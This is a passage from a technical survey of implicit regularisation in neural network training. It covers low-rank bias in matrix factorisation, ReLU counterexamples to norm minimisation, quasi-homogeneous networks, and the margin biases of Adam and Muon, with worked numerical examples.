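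*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to products of any number of matrices. In this result, training still minimises the nuclear norm, although the representation cost at depth L is proportional to Σsᵢ^(2/L), where the sᵢ are the singular values. Minimising one doesn't always minimise the other. Suppose training ends at the matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and the measurements don't change if we add ½ to the entries (1, 2) and (2, 1). The singular values 1 and 1 then become 1.5 and 0.5. Their sum is still 2, but at depth three the sum of their 2/3 powers falls from 2 to 1.94.

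Arora and colleagues also doubted the conjecture for two layers. They trained networks of different depths to complete random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Training came close to the minimum nuclear norm at every depth when many entries were known, but when few were known it ended at matrices with a nuclear norm above the minimum that were closer to low rank. This effect was stronger in deeper networks, which also predicted the unknown entries better.

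Their explanation is that, in a network with L layers, a singular value s changes at a rate proportional to s^(2−2/L) times how steeply the loss falls in its direction. If the loss is equally steep in two directions, the gap between a large singular value and a small one widens, because one that is ten times as large grows 10 times as fast with two layers and about 22 times as fast with three.

### Rank grows one step at a time

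Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) settled the question with a 4 × 4 counterexample in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. The matrix is symmetric, and its known entries are 1 in position (1, 3), 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. They factorised it as W = UUᵀ, so the squared norm of the weights equals the nuclear norm of W.

The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits these entries has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400. Training from vanishingly small weights instead ends at vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), which has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002, about 50 times the minimum. For the unknown entry (2, 2), the minimum-norm fit predicts 100, while the trained network predicts 10,000.

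The reason lies in the first stage of training. While U is tiny, the loss is nearly linear in W, and gradient flow follows

dU/dt ≈ QU,

where Q contains the known entries and has zeros elsewhere. Each eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ grows like e^(μt), so the one with the largest eigenvalue soon dwarfs the others. By the time U reaches full size, it has essentially one direction. In this example a matrix with one direction can fit all the known entries, and training stops there, however large the norm.

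If one direction is not enough to fit the data, training slows near a saddle point, which is the best rank-one fit it can find. Then a second direction grows. The simplest case is a matrix whose entries are all known. If its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and the corresponding eigenvalues of the learned matrix both start at 10⁻⁶, Li and colleagues' equations imply that the first reaches half its final size at time 2.5 and the second at time 6.9.

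Li and colleagues describe this as an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. It trains a rank-one matrix until the loss stops falling, adds a tiny new column in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, trains again, and repeats until the fit is perfect. They proved that gradient flow from vanishing weights follows the first phase of the algorithm if Q's largest eigenvalue is positive and unique. For later phases, they need further assumptions about how training approaches each saddle point. In simulations with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, the path of gradient descent came closer to the algorithm's path as the starting weights shrank.

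A greedy search doesn't always find the lowest rank. Finding it is computationally hard in the worst case, so we shouldn't expect gradient descent to do it for every dataset.

### An example in which every norm goes to infinity

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2 × 2 matrix to show that no other norm explains the outcome either. The known entries are W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1 and W₂₂ = 0, and W₁₁ = w is missing.

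| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 |

Every perfect fit has rank two, but the fits get closer to rank one as w grows. Every norm of the fit also tends to infinity with w, so a choice of w that keeps a norm low also keeps the fit away from rank one.

The determinant of W decides which one training makes. Under gradient flow, a singular value changes at a rate proportional to a power of itself, and the power is at least 1. A positive singular value can therefore shrink towards zero but never reach it in finite time, so the determinant never changes sign. If it starts out positive, then at all times

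wW₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁.

Once training has brought the three known entries to within 0.01 of their targets, the right-hand side is at least 0.98 and W₂₂ is at most 0.01 in size, so w is at least 98 in size. As the error goes to zero, w goes to infinity.

The theorem holds for linear networks of depth two or more, trained with the squared error by gradient flow. The layers must start balanced, and the determinant of their product must start positive, which has probability ½ under common random initialisations, however small the starting weights are. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only two-layer networks whose layers' product starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which the missing entry grew as the loss fell.

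Norm and rank still conflict when W₂₂ is not exactly zero, though the norm no longer has to be infinite. Suppose W₂₂ is 0.01. The smallest nuclear norm is still 2, but a fit with a non-negative determinant needs w ≥ 100, so its nuclear norm is at least 100. At w = 100, the matrix has rank one.

Razin and Cohen suggest that a tendency towards low rank may explain why deep learning generalises. They found the same tendency in experiments with tensors (arrays with more than two indices), whose factorisation corresponds to a kind of nonlinear network.

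### A ReLU network that learns the right function at too high a norm

In ReLU networks, low rank can mean that all the neurons' incoming weights point along one line. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) studied data that such a network can fit exactly, because a single "teacher" neuron σ(v*·x) generates the labels. Every training input is within 45° of v*. The student is a two-layer ReLU network of any width, trained with the squared error starting from balanced weights.

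They proved that gradient flow fits the data perfectly and that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the final network tends to one in which every active neuron is a positive multiple of v*. This network has rank one and agrees with the teacher on all inputs. The theorem requires some mild conditions on the data and at least one neuron that has a positive output weight and starts out active on some example. With 20 random neurons, the chance that at least one meets this condition is at least 99.7%.

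Yet a network of rank two can sometimes fit the same data with a smaller norm. Take the teacher v* = (0, 3, 4) and the training inputs

- (1, 0.1, 2), with label 8.3,
- (−1, 0.1, 2), with label 8.3,
- (0, 0, 1), with label 4.

All three inputs are within 43° of v*. The teacher has length 5, so a balanced network of rank one that computes it has a squared norm of 10. Now consider the network

σ(−0.3x₁ + 4x₃) + σ(0.6x₁).

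On the first input it outputs 7.7 + 0.6, on the second 8.3 + 0, and on the third 4 + 0, so it fits all three labels. When balanced, its squared norm is 2(4.01 + 0.6) ≈ 9.22. But it outputs 0 on the new input (0, 1, 0), where the teacher outputs 3. A training method that minimised the norm would learn the wrong function from these data.

The general construction splits the training inputs into two groups. Let p be a vector with p·x ≥ 0 on the first group and p·x = 0 on the second, and let q be a vector with q·x = 0 on the first group and q·x ≥ 0 on the second. If we subtract p from v* and add a second neuron with weights p − q, the second neuron's output exactly offsets the reduction in the first's. On the first group the second neuron outputs p·x, and on the second group its input is −q·x ≤ 0, so it outputs 0. In the example, p = (0.3, 3, 0) and q = (−0.3, 3, 0).

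For a small multiple of p, the first neuron becomes shorter by the component of p along v*, and the second neuron adds the length of p − q. With the best scaling of q, the exchange pays off if

cos ∠(p, q) > sin ∠(p, v*).

When p is at an acute angle to v*, this condition means that the two angles add up to less than 90°. In the example they are 11° and 53°. Chistikov and colleagues proved that, when there are as many examples as input dimensions, no rank-one network has the minimum norm if some choice of p and q satisfies the condition. Otherwise, leaving aside the borderline case, the rank-one networks that training approaches are exactly the minimum-norm fits. Inputs at right angles to each other never satisfy the condition, which agrees with the earlier theorem of Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion. The result refutes their conjecture that the preference for the minimum norm extends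 beyond such data.

Training does not find the lower-norm network because that network needs a neuron that is active on the first input and inactive on the second. While the weights are tiny, every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one example turns until it is active on all of them. Neurons with negative output weights turn until they are inactive on every example and stop updating. The neurons that are still active then grow while staying closely aligned, and turn together towards v*. Most of the proof is spent showing that they stay aligned.

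For ten examples, the proof requires starting weights with a scale below 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁰, even with the most favourable constants. The experiments used much larger scales, down to about 10⁻⁸. They used networks of 200 neurons, ordinary gradient descent, and inputs at angles of around 45° to the teacher, some larger. In dimensions from 4 to 1,024, the largest angle between active neurons at the end of training was smaller when the starting scale was smaller, as the theorem predicts.

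### A ReLU network that keeps a higher rank than it needs

Since the teacher in these experiments has rank one, the data favour a low-rank solution. On some other data, ReLU training doesn't minimise the rank either. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, proved this for a network with two input units, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The training set has two examples, whose input vectors are between 90° and 180° apart and whose label vectors are not parallel. All inputs and labels have length 1.

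Two neurons that point in opposite directions can fit such data, with each active on one input, and their incoming weights form a rank-one matrix. But if gradient flow starts close to zero and reaches a perfect fit, the matrix always has rank two. This is because once a neuron is active on only one input, its incoming weights can move only along that input. The two neurons therefore end up pointing roughly along the two inputs, which are less than 180° apart.

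Timor and colleagues proved that the final matrix is far from rank one by any reasonable measure, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the starting weights get smaller. In their experiment, the inputs were about 91° apart and the labels were at right angles. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and all 79 ended with a matrix clearly of rank two.

On these data, if each neuron is initially active on a different input, the squared norm at the end of training tends to 4 as the starting weights shrink. No ReLU network of this kind can fit the labels with a smaller squared norm, and the smallest for a network with opposite neurons that fits them is about 5.6. Training here minimises the norm but not the rank, whereas with a single teacher neuron it can do the reverse, so neither quantity alone predicts where training from small weights ends.

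Timor and colleagues also have a positive result for deep networks, but it assumes that the network has minimum norm. If a network of depth k fits the data with weight matrices of norm at most B, then in the minimum-norm fit of a larger depth k′, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its norm is on average at least B^(−k/k′). A ratio of 1 means the matrix has rank one. With B = 2, k = 3 and k′ = 30, the average is at least 0.93. This is consistent with Jacot's finding that the representation cost becomes a kind of rank at great depth. The result of Timor and colleagues applies to training with a penalty on the weights if training finds the global minimum, but nobody has shown that gradient descent without a penalty reaches the minimum-norm fit.

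### From saddle to saddle

All of these outcomes are consistent with the mechanism described earlier for inputs at right angles. In that mechanism, tiny neurons first align with a few directions and then grow one direction at a time, and training pauses near a saddle point before each new direction. The number of directions depends on the data. There is only one direction when all the inputs are close to the teacher, but there can be two when two inputs are more than 90° apart.

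Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, proved the first step for deep networks. With the squared error, gradient flow follows

dθ/dt = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ)) ∇f_θ(xᵢ).

If the weights have size δ in a homogeneous network of order L, the output has size δ^L and is negligible next to the labels. Dropping it leaves gradient ascent on

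N(θ) = Σᵢ yᵢ f_θ(xᵢ),

which measures how well the outputs correlate with the labels. Kumar and Haupt show that for L > 2 the weights stay small for a time proportional to 1/δ^(L−2). By the end of that time, either they point almost exactly towards a KKT point of the problem of maximising N at a fixed norm, or they have shrunk much closer to zero. This is a different problem from the minimum-norm problem in the theorem of Lyu and Li, and training meets its KKT points at the start, not at the end. For L = 4, starting weights a tenth as large make this stage a hundred times as long.

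The weights then escape from zero. Kumar and Haupt (2025) proved in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* that if the KKT direction is a strict enough local maximum of N, training after the escape closely follows the path it would have taken from a tiny start exactly along that direction. This path leads to the first saddle point. Under further conditions, neurons whose weights are negligible at the escape stay negligible until training reaches that saddle point.

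Their experiment trained a network of 50 hidden neurons with the activation z² on labels from a network with two neurons. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. The few neurons that stood out just before the first drop were still the only ones with sizeable weights at the next plateau.

Both papers assume that the gradient of the output changes smoothly with the weights. This assumption excludes the ReLU but allows its square and higher powers, as well as deep linear networks. Maennel and colleagues had already established the early alignment for two-layer ReLU networks.

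Less is certain beyond the first saddle point. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study saddle points at which the incoming and outgoing weights of some neurons are zero. They prove that if training starts close enough to such a point, it stays nearby for a long time while the small weights of these idle neurons again converge in direction. In their experiments, training then escaped and moved to another saddle point of the same kind, but they did not prove this. The whole sequence of moves between saddle points has been proved for diagonal linear networks and for some two-layer networks on special data, but it is an open problem for deep networks.

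The broader idea that gradient descent favours low-complexity solutions in realistic nonlinear networks also remains unproved, and Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) still call it a conjecture in *Compressive Sensing*. Even a full proof that training moves from saddle to saddle would not show that it minimises the representation cost. In Li and colleagues' 4 × 4 matrix example, training follows that pattern throughout and still ends at 50 times the minimum.

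## Other optimisers, biases and skip connections

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient descent on homogeneous networks. In practice, networks usually have biases, skip connections or normalisation layers, and people often train them with other optimisers, such as Adam or Muon. For classification, researchers have extended Lyu and Li's theorem to other architectures and other optimisers. Under suitable conditions, training still leads to a KKT point of a minimum-norm problem, but the norm is often no longer ‖θ‖.

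### Where homogeneity fails

Take a network with a bias b in its second hidden layer, and another with a skip connection that adds the input x to the output of a neuron. If we multiply all their weights by c, the outputs change as follows:

aσ(w₂σ(w₁x) + b) becomes c³ · aσ(w₂σ(w₁x) + b/c)

a(σ(wx) + x) becomes c² · a(σ(wx) + x/c)

Scaling up all the weights makes the bias and skip-connection terms smaller relative to the rest of the output, so it can change the predicted class. Lyu and Li's proof depends on Euler's theorem, θ·∇f = Lf, which fails for both networks.

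### Weights that count differently

Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, restored the scaling by giving each weight its own factor. In the network with the bias, multiplying a, w₁ and w₂ by c^(1/3) and b by c^(2/3) multiplies the output by c. A network is quasi-homogeneous if there are rates λᵢ ≥ 0 such that multiplying every weight θᵢ by c^(λᵢ) multiplies the output by c. In a homogeneous network of order L, every weight has rate 1/L.

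For gradient flow with the exponential loss, they proved that training leads to a KKT point of a new problem. It minimises

½ Σ λᵢθᵢ², summed only over the weights with the highest rate,

subject to the usual constraints. All the other weights drop out of the norm.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows why. Let its first coefficient be a single weight u and its second a product v₁v₂. A coefficient of size s adds s² to ‖θ‖² if it is a single weight, but only 2s if it is a product. For s = 1,000, these are 1,000,000 and 2,000. The logistic loss drives the coefficients to infinity, so eventually only u's contribution to ‖θ‖² matters.

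This can make a classifier worse. Kunin and colleagues consider inputs that fill two balls of radius r, one for each class, with centres μ and −μ at distance 1 from the origin. With one weight per input, training places the classifier's boundary at distance 1 − r from the balls, the largest distance possible. If some coefficients are instead products of several weights, and the part of μ in those coordinates has length ½, their formula gives a distance of 0.15 for r = 0.51, instead of 0.49. The distance is smaller because training shrinks the single-weight coefficients as far as the data allow.

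The theorem needs two assumptions that Lyu and Li's does not. The weights must converge after rescaling by their rates, and the network must be unable to classify the training data correctly when the highest-rate weights are at or near zero. The second assumption failed in the experiment with the balls when r fell below ½. The highest-rate coefficient then went to zero, and training minimised the norm of the weights with the next-highest rate. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that this cascade happens in general.

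In a fully connected network with biases in every layer, only the output bias has the highest rate. The theorem therefore applies only if the network needs that bias to classify the data, and a wide network usually doesn't need it.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of a layer to a fixed mean and size, have a more drastic effect. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant doesn't change the network's output, so those weights have rate 0. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, only the weights and biases of the last layer count towards the norm.

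Kunin and colleagues worked out the global minimum for networks that can map the training examples to any normalised features. At this minimum, the network maps all training examples of a class to the same point in the last hidden layer, and the points for different classes are spread out symmetrically. Experimenters had already observed this pattern, called neural collapse, in trained networks. But the problem constrains the earlier layers only through their outputs on the training examples, so it doesn't determine what the network does with new inputs.

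### Nearly homogeneous networks

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* keeps the Euclidean norm and allows a small error in Euler's theorem instead. A network is near-M-homogeneous if

|θ·∇f(x) − M f(x)| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M, and if similar polynomials bound the output and its gradient. The error can then grow at most like ‖θ‖^(M−1), while the output can grow like ‖θ‖^M. For f(x) = aσ(wx) + b, we have M = 2 and the left-hand side is |b|, which is at most ‖θ‖.

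As the weights grow, such a network approaches a homogeneous one,

f_H(x) = lim f_{cθ}(x)/c^M as c → ∞.

In the example, this is aσ(wx), without the bias.

Training must also reach a lower loss than Lyu and Li required. Their threshold was a total exponential loss of 1, and the new threshold in the example is e^(−‖θ‖). Below this new threshold, every example has a score above ‖θ‖. The bias can contribute at most ‖θ‖, so aσ(wx) alone must classify every example correctly.

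From then on, the normalised margin rises almost steadily, the direction of the weights converges, and the loss and the norm change at the same rates as in a homogeneous network. If the gradient also behaves regularly for large weights, the weights converge to the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem for f_H. Under further smoothness conditions, all these results hold for gradient descent with any fixed step size η, once the loss is below a constant times 1/η.

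The definition covers a large share of practical architectures, including fully connected and convolutional networks with biases, and residual networks and DenseNets without batch normalisation. The activation can be ReLU or a smooth relative such as GELU or SwiGLU, which are common in language models. Normalisation layers and softmax don't qualify, because their outputs stay bounded however large their inputs become. This excludes transformers with standard attention, which most large language models use.

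The KKT result covers fewer networks because its regularity condition requires f_H to have a continuous gradient. ReLU networks do not meet this condition, and neither do GELU networks, because their limit f_H is a ReLU network. For both kinds of network, the theorem therefore shows that the margin grows and the parameters converge in direction, but not that the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions.

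Where the KKT part does apply, it concerns the minimum-norm problem for a plain network without skip connections. If a block of a residual network computes x + W₂σ(W₁x), the first term is negligible for large weights, so f_H contains only W₂σ(W₁x).

For the network aσ(wx) + b, Kunin and colleagues' theorem gives the norm b², while the near-homogeneous theorem gives a² + w². Which theorem applies depends on whether the network needs its bias to fit the data. If the inputs 1 and −1 are labeled +1 and −1, the single neuron outputs zero on one of them, so the network needs its bias and b² is the relevant norm. With a second neuron, the network can fit the same data without a bias by computing σ(x) − σ(−x), so training can reach the threshold of the near-homogeneous theorem.

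Skip connections can cause the rescaled weights to diverge. Kunin and colleagues list a network with neurons aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + xⱼ), in which wⱼ has rate 0. Adding xⱼ is the same as adding 1 to the jth entry of wⱼ. The network is homogeneous in the shifted weights, and the shift leaves the gradients unchanged, so by balancedness both layers grow together. The weights with rate 0 therefore go to infinity, and the quasi-homogeneous theorem doesn't apply.

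### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent is a form of steepest descent. For a given norm, steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps of a given length in that norm. With the Euclidean norm, the step follows the negative gradient, which gives gradient descent. With the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute change in any weight), every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient sets the direction, which gives sign descent. With the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), only the weight with the largest absolute gradient moves, which gives coordinate descent.

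*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to the whole family of steepest descent methods. Under the same assumptions, when the steps are infinitely small, every limiting direction is the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem, with ‖θ‖ measured in the norm that defines the optimiser.

The main step of the proof carries over with one change. Let v be the speed ‖dθ/dt‖ in the chosen norm. The loss ℒ falls at the rate v², so the smoothed margin γ̃ satisfies

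d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ v²/(ℒ log(1/ℒ)) − Lv/‖θ‖.

Euler's theorem again gives L ℒ log(1/ℒ) ≤ −θ·∇ℒ. In steepest descent, v is the largest value of u·∇ℒ over all vectors u of norm 1, so −θ·∇ℒ is at most ‖θ‖v. The right-hand side is therefore non-negative, so the margin in the optimiser's norm can't decrease.

A linear classifier with two weights, trained from zero on the single input (2, 1) with label +1, shows how the results differ between optimisers. Gradient descent updates the weights by multiples of (2, 1), sign descent by multiples of (1, 1), and coordinate descent by multiples of (1, 0). The table shows each result scaled so that the training example has a score of 1.

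| Optimiser | Weights | Euclidean norm | Largest weight | Sum of weights | Score on (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.447 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.471 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.167 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each optimiser finds the weights that are smallest in its own norm, and the network trained with sign descent puts the new input in a different class from the other two.

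In networks, the norms also treat width differently. One neuron with both weights equal to 1 computes σ(x), and 100 neurons whose weights are all 0.1 together compute the same function. The squared Euclidean norm is 2 for both networks, but the ℓ∞ norm (the largest weight) falls from 1 to 0.1, while the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the weights) rises from 2 to 20. A small ℓ∞ norm therefore favours spreading a function over all the neurons, and a small ℓ₁ norm favours using few.

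Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether this matters for generalisation. They trained wider two-layer networks on random inputs labelled by a small network with few nonzero weights. After the networks had fitted the data, each optimiser increased the margin in its own norm. Coordinate descent had more runs that generalised well, as one would expect when the labels come from a sparse network, but its best runs weren't always the ones with the largest ℓ₁-norm margin.

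They also switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent when the network first fitted all the training data. This improved test accuracy only slightly, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Most of the benefit therefore arose before the data were fitted, and the theorem describes only training after that point.

### Adam and Muon

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight against m by

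η · m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the averaging and without ε, the ratio is the gradient divided by its absolute value, so Adam reduces to sign descent.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the running average of the gradient as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, and moves against UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. This idealised version is steepest descent for the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix.

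For linear classifiers, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) showed that Adam without ε reaches the largest ℓ∞-norm margin. In February 2026, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extended this to networks. Adam leads to a KKT point of the max-margin problem in which the norm is the largest absolute weight. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices.

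In practice, people often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. The combined norm is then the larger of Adam's norm and Muon's spectral norm, with the spectral norm first multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing one learning rate therefore changes which solution has the smallest norm.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The network's output has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, which excludes the ReLU but allows its square.
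- The learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). For two layers that is t^(−1/2), and for ten layers t^(−0.9).
- The direction of the weights converges, and the normalised margin stays positive in the limit.
- Adam uses no ε, and Muon computes UVᵀ exactly.

The result also holds for ReLU networks if the gradients of the outputs converge after rescaling. This happens, for example, if each neuron eventually stops switching on and off on the training examples. The condition appeared to fail in the paper's ReLU experiments.

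Those experiments trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. With both the squared and the ordinary ReLU, gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest Euclidean margin. Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞-norm margins. The directions had nearly settled halfway through training.

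### The constants that prevent division by zero

The default ε for Adam in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸. The gradients eventually become much smaller than this, so the denominator is almost exactly ε for every weight, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. So with ε > 0, the final direction for linear classifiers is the Euclidean one.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated that if the learning rate falls like 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))². For the default ε, (log(1/ε))² is about 340. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞-norm margin.

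The number of steps needed to get most of the way to the Euclidean answer grows like a power of 1/ε. By the time the updates change, the weight vector has a length of order log(1/ε), and after that it moves only logarithmically in the sum of the step sizes, so changing its direction takes a very long time. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the number of steps is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

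Tsilivis and colleagues saw both phases when they trained two-layer networks on two MNIST digits. With Adam at the default ε, the ℓ∞-norm margin first increased, as it does with sign descent, then decreased somewhat while the Euclidean margin slowly grew. The later phase appeared only at losses below 10⁻⁷, so although the Euclidean norm describes the limit, the ℓ∞ norm better describes an ordinary run.

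Muon has the same problem, and Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, analysed it in October 2026. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow for large matrices. The standard implementation divides the matrix by its Euclidean length plus ε = 10⁻⁷, and then applies the polynomial

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

to its singular values five times, which brings most of them close to 1. Wu and colleagues proved that for linear classification with any fixed number of repetitions, any fixed ε > 0 and small enough steps, the weights converge to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

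For very small singular values, only the first term of the polynomial matters, so five repetitions multiply them by 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485. If the gradient matrix G is small enough, the whole update is about 485G/ε, which is a gradient step. With the default ε, this approximation is accurate only when the length of G is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Removing ε doesn't make the optimiser maximise the spectral margin. In the matrix version of the two-weight example, the only input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Euclidean solution has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution has equal entries. With ε = 0 and five repetitions, the ratio is between 5/9 and 3/4, so the larger input entry gets the smaller weight and the solution maximises neither margin.

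Wu and colleagues recover the spectral margin by repeatedly applying the polynomial (3s − s³)/2, which converges to 1 from every s between 0 and 1, and letting the number of repetitions grow with log t. Their schedule requires 69 repetitions at the millionth step. It is still unknown whether the standard polynomial with a fixed ε also recovers the spectral margin.

### One example at a time

The results for Adam described so far assume that each step uses the whole training set. Soudry and colleagues' maximum-margin result for linear classifiers still holds when SGD replaces gradient descent, but Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, found that Adam's ℓ∞ result does not carry over to training on one example at a time.

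Baek and colleagues studied linear classifiers on inputs whose entries all have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2) and (3, 3, −3, −3). The gradient from one example is a multiple of its input, so its square is the same for every weight. If Adam processes one example per step, it therefore divides every weight's update by the same number. Baek and colleagues proved that the classifier then converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, if the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. If each step uses the whole training set, the gradients of different examples partly cancel before Adam squares them, so the denominators can differ between weights, and the classifier again converges to the ℓ∞ maximum-margin direction.

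For general data, the analysis covers a simplified version of the algorithm in which the average of the squared gradients has a very long memory. If this version converges, it maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Sign descent with momentum, by contrast, keeps its ℓ∞ bias for every batch size if the momentum is close enough to 1.

### The learning-rate schedule

The February theorem for Adam requires a learning rate that falls quickly. In November, Gronich and Vardi (2026) showed in *Watch Your Step* that the ℓ∞ norm does not always describe Adam's bias when the learning rate falls more slowly.

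Suppose the learning rate is proportional to t^α and every weight moves by the full learning rate at each step, as in sign descent. The weights then grow like t^(1+α) and the scores like t^(L(1+α)), and the logarithm of the loss falls in proportion to the scores. Adam's average of the squared gradients reduces the contribution of old gradients only by a fixed factor β₂ per step. If L(1+α) is greater than 1, the gradients would shrink faster than this average can decay, so old gradients come to dominate the denominators and slow the weights down.

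As a result, the loss falls roughly like β₂^(t/2), whatever the schedule. With the usual β₂ = 0.999, it falls by a factor of 10 about every 4,600 steps.

| Exponent α | For three layers | Norm in the minimum-norm problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | ℓ∞, for smooth networks whose direction converges |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞, if the gradient's direction converges and no entry of it tends to zero |
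| Above 1/L − ½ | Above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the training path |

A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the last row for every network with more than two layers. In that case, the ratios between the denominators of different weights stop changing. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a different fixed step size for each weight, determined by the gradients from earlier in training. The limiting direction is that of a KKT point for the norm Σ √ωⱼ θⱼ², where the ωⱼ are the fixed proportions of the averaged squared gradients.

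Gronich and Vardi also proved that no fixed norm can take its place. For deep linear networks with one neuron per layer, they showed that if Adam always ends at a KKT point of minimising some function of the weights under the usual constraints, that function must be constant. The argument resembles the one for a single ReLU neuron in regression. With the training data fixed, changing the starting weights can move the end point to any direction in a whole region, so the function must take the same value throughout that region. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every convex function, including the square of every norm.

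They trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images with ε = 0 until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The learning rate schedule t^(−0.7) gave the largest ℓ∞-norm margin. With a constant learning rate, that margin was small and falling. In runs with the default ε, the margins were similar for most of training, and the order of the schedules stayed the same to the end.

### What happens to the Euclidean cost

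The representation cost R(f) uses the Euclidean norm, so the ℓ∞ and spectral theorems give no reason to expect a low R(f) from Adam or Muon. We could define a separate representation cost for each optimiser, using the ℓ∞ norm for Adam and the spectral norm for Muon. Each would be the smallest norm of any weights with which the architecture computes f, and we could restate the hypothesis in terms of it.

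Representation cost can rank functions very differently when it is measured with the ℓ∞ norm instead of the Euclidean norm. For a model with P weights, the squared Euclidean norm is at most P times the square of the largest weight. The fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm can therefore have up to P times the minimum squared Euclidean norm, and linear models can come close to this bound. For example, a linear model might have to fit one data point with 100 input values, one equal to 1 and the others to 0.001. The fit with the smallest Euclidean norm relies almost entirely on the large value. The fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm gives all 100 values the same weight, and its squared Euclidean norm is about 83 times as large.

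The restated hypothesis also has the same difficulty as the original, since the theorems guarantee only a KKT point in every norm. It makes the link to generalisation harder to explain too, because networks trained with gradient descent, Adam and Muon can all generalise well, although the theorems associate them with different norms. Either each of these norms is a useful measure of simplicity on the data, or something else accounts for much of the success. The experiment in which Tsilivis and colleagues switched optimisers after the data were fitted supports the second explanation, at least for their task.

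Even the restated hypothesis has no fixed representation cost when Adam trains a network of more than two layers with a constant learning rate. The weighted norm depends on gradients from earlier in the same run, so we can compute it only after training, and we can't use it to predict from the data and architecture alone which function Adam will find.

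## Finite training and weight decay

The margin theorems describe infinitely long training on a loss with no regularization penalty. Real runs usually stop long before the direction of the weights converges, and many use weight decay.

### How long the limit takes

For gradient flow with the logistic loss, ‖θ‖^L grows in proportion to log t, whatever the depth L. In linear classification, the distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t. Suppose a network's margin approaches its limit at the same rate, leaving a gap of c/log t for some constant c. Halving the gap then requires doubling log t, which means squaring the training time, since 2 log t = log(t²). A run of a million steps would have to continue to 10¹² steps, which takes about 2,700 years at a million steps a day.

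No theorem gives this rate for networks in general, but the proof by Lyu and Li leads to a similar limit. Their smoothed margin never falls, and it is at most (log N)/‖θ‖^L below the true margin. As a fraction of the smoothed margin, the difference is at most

(log N) / log(1/ℒ),

where ℒ is the loss summed over all N examples. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, log N is 10.8. To bring this fraction down to 10%, the loss has to fall to about 10⁻⁴⁷, which is too small for the common 32-bit number format. Until then, the theorem doesn't rule out that the true margin will later drop by almost a tenth. Halving the fraction again takes a loss of 10⁻⁹⁴.

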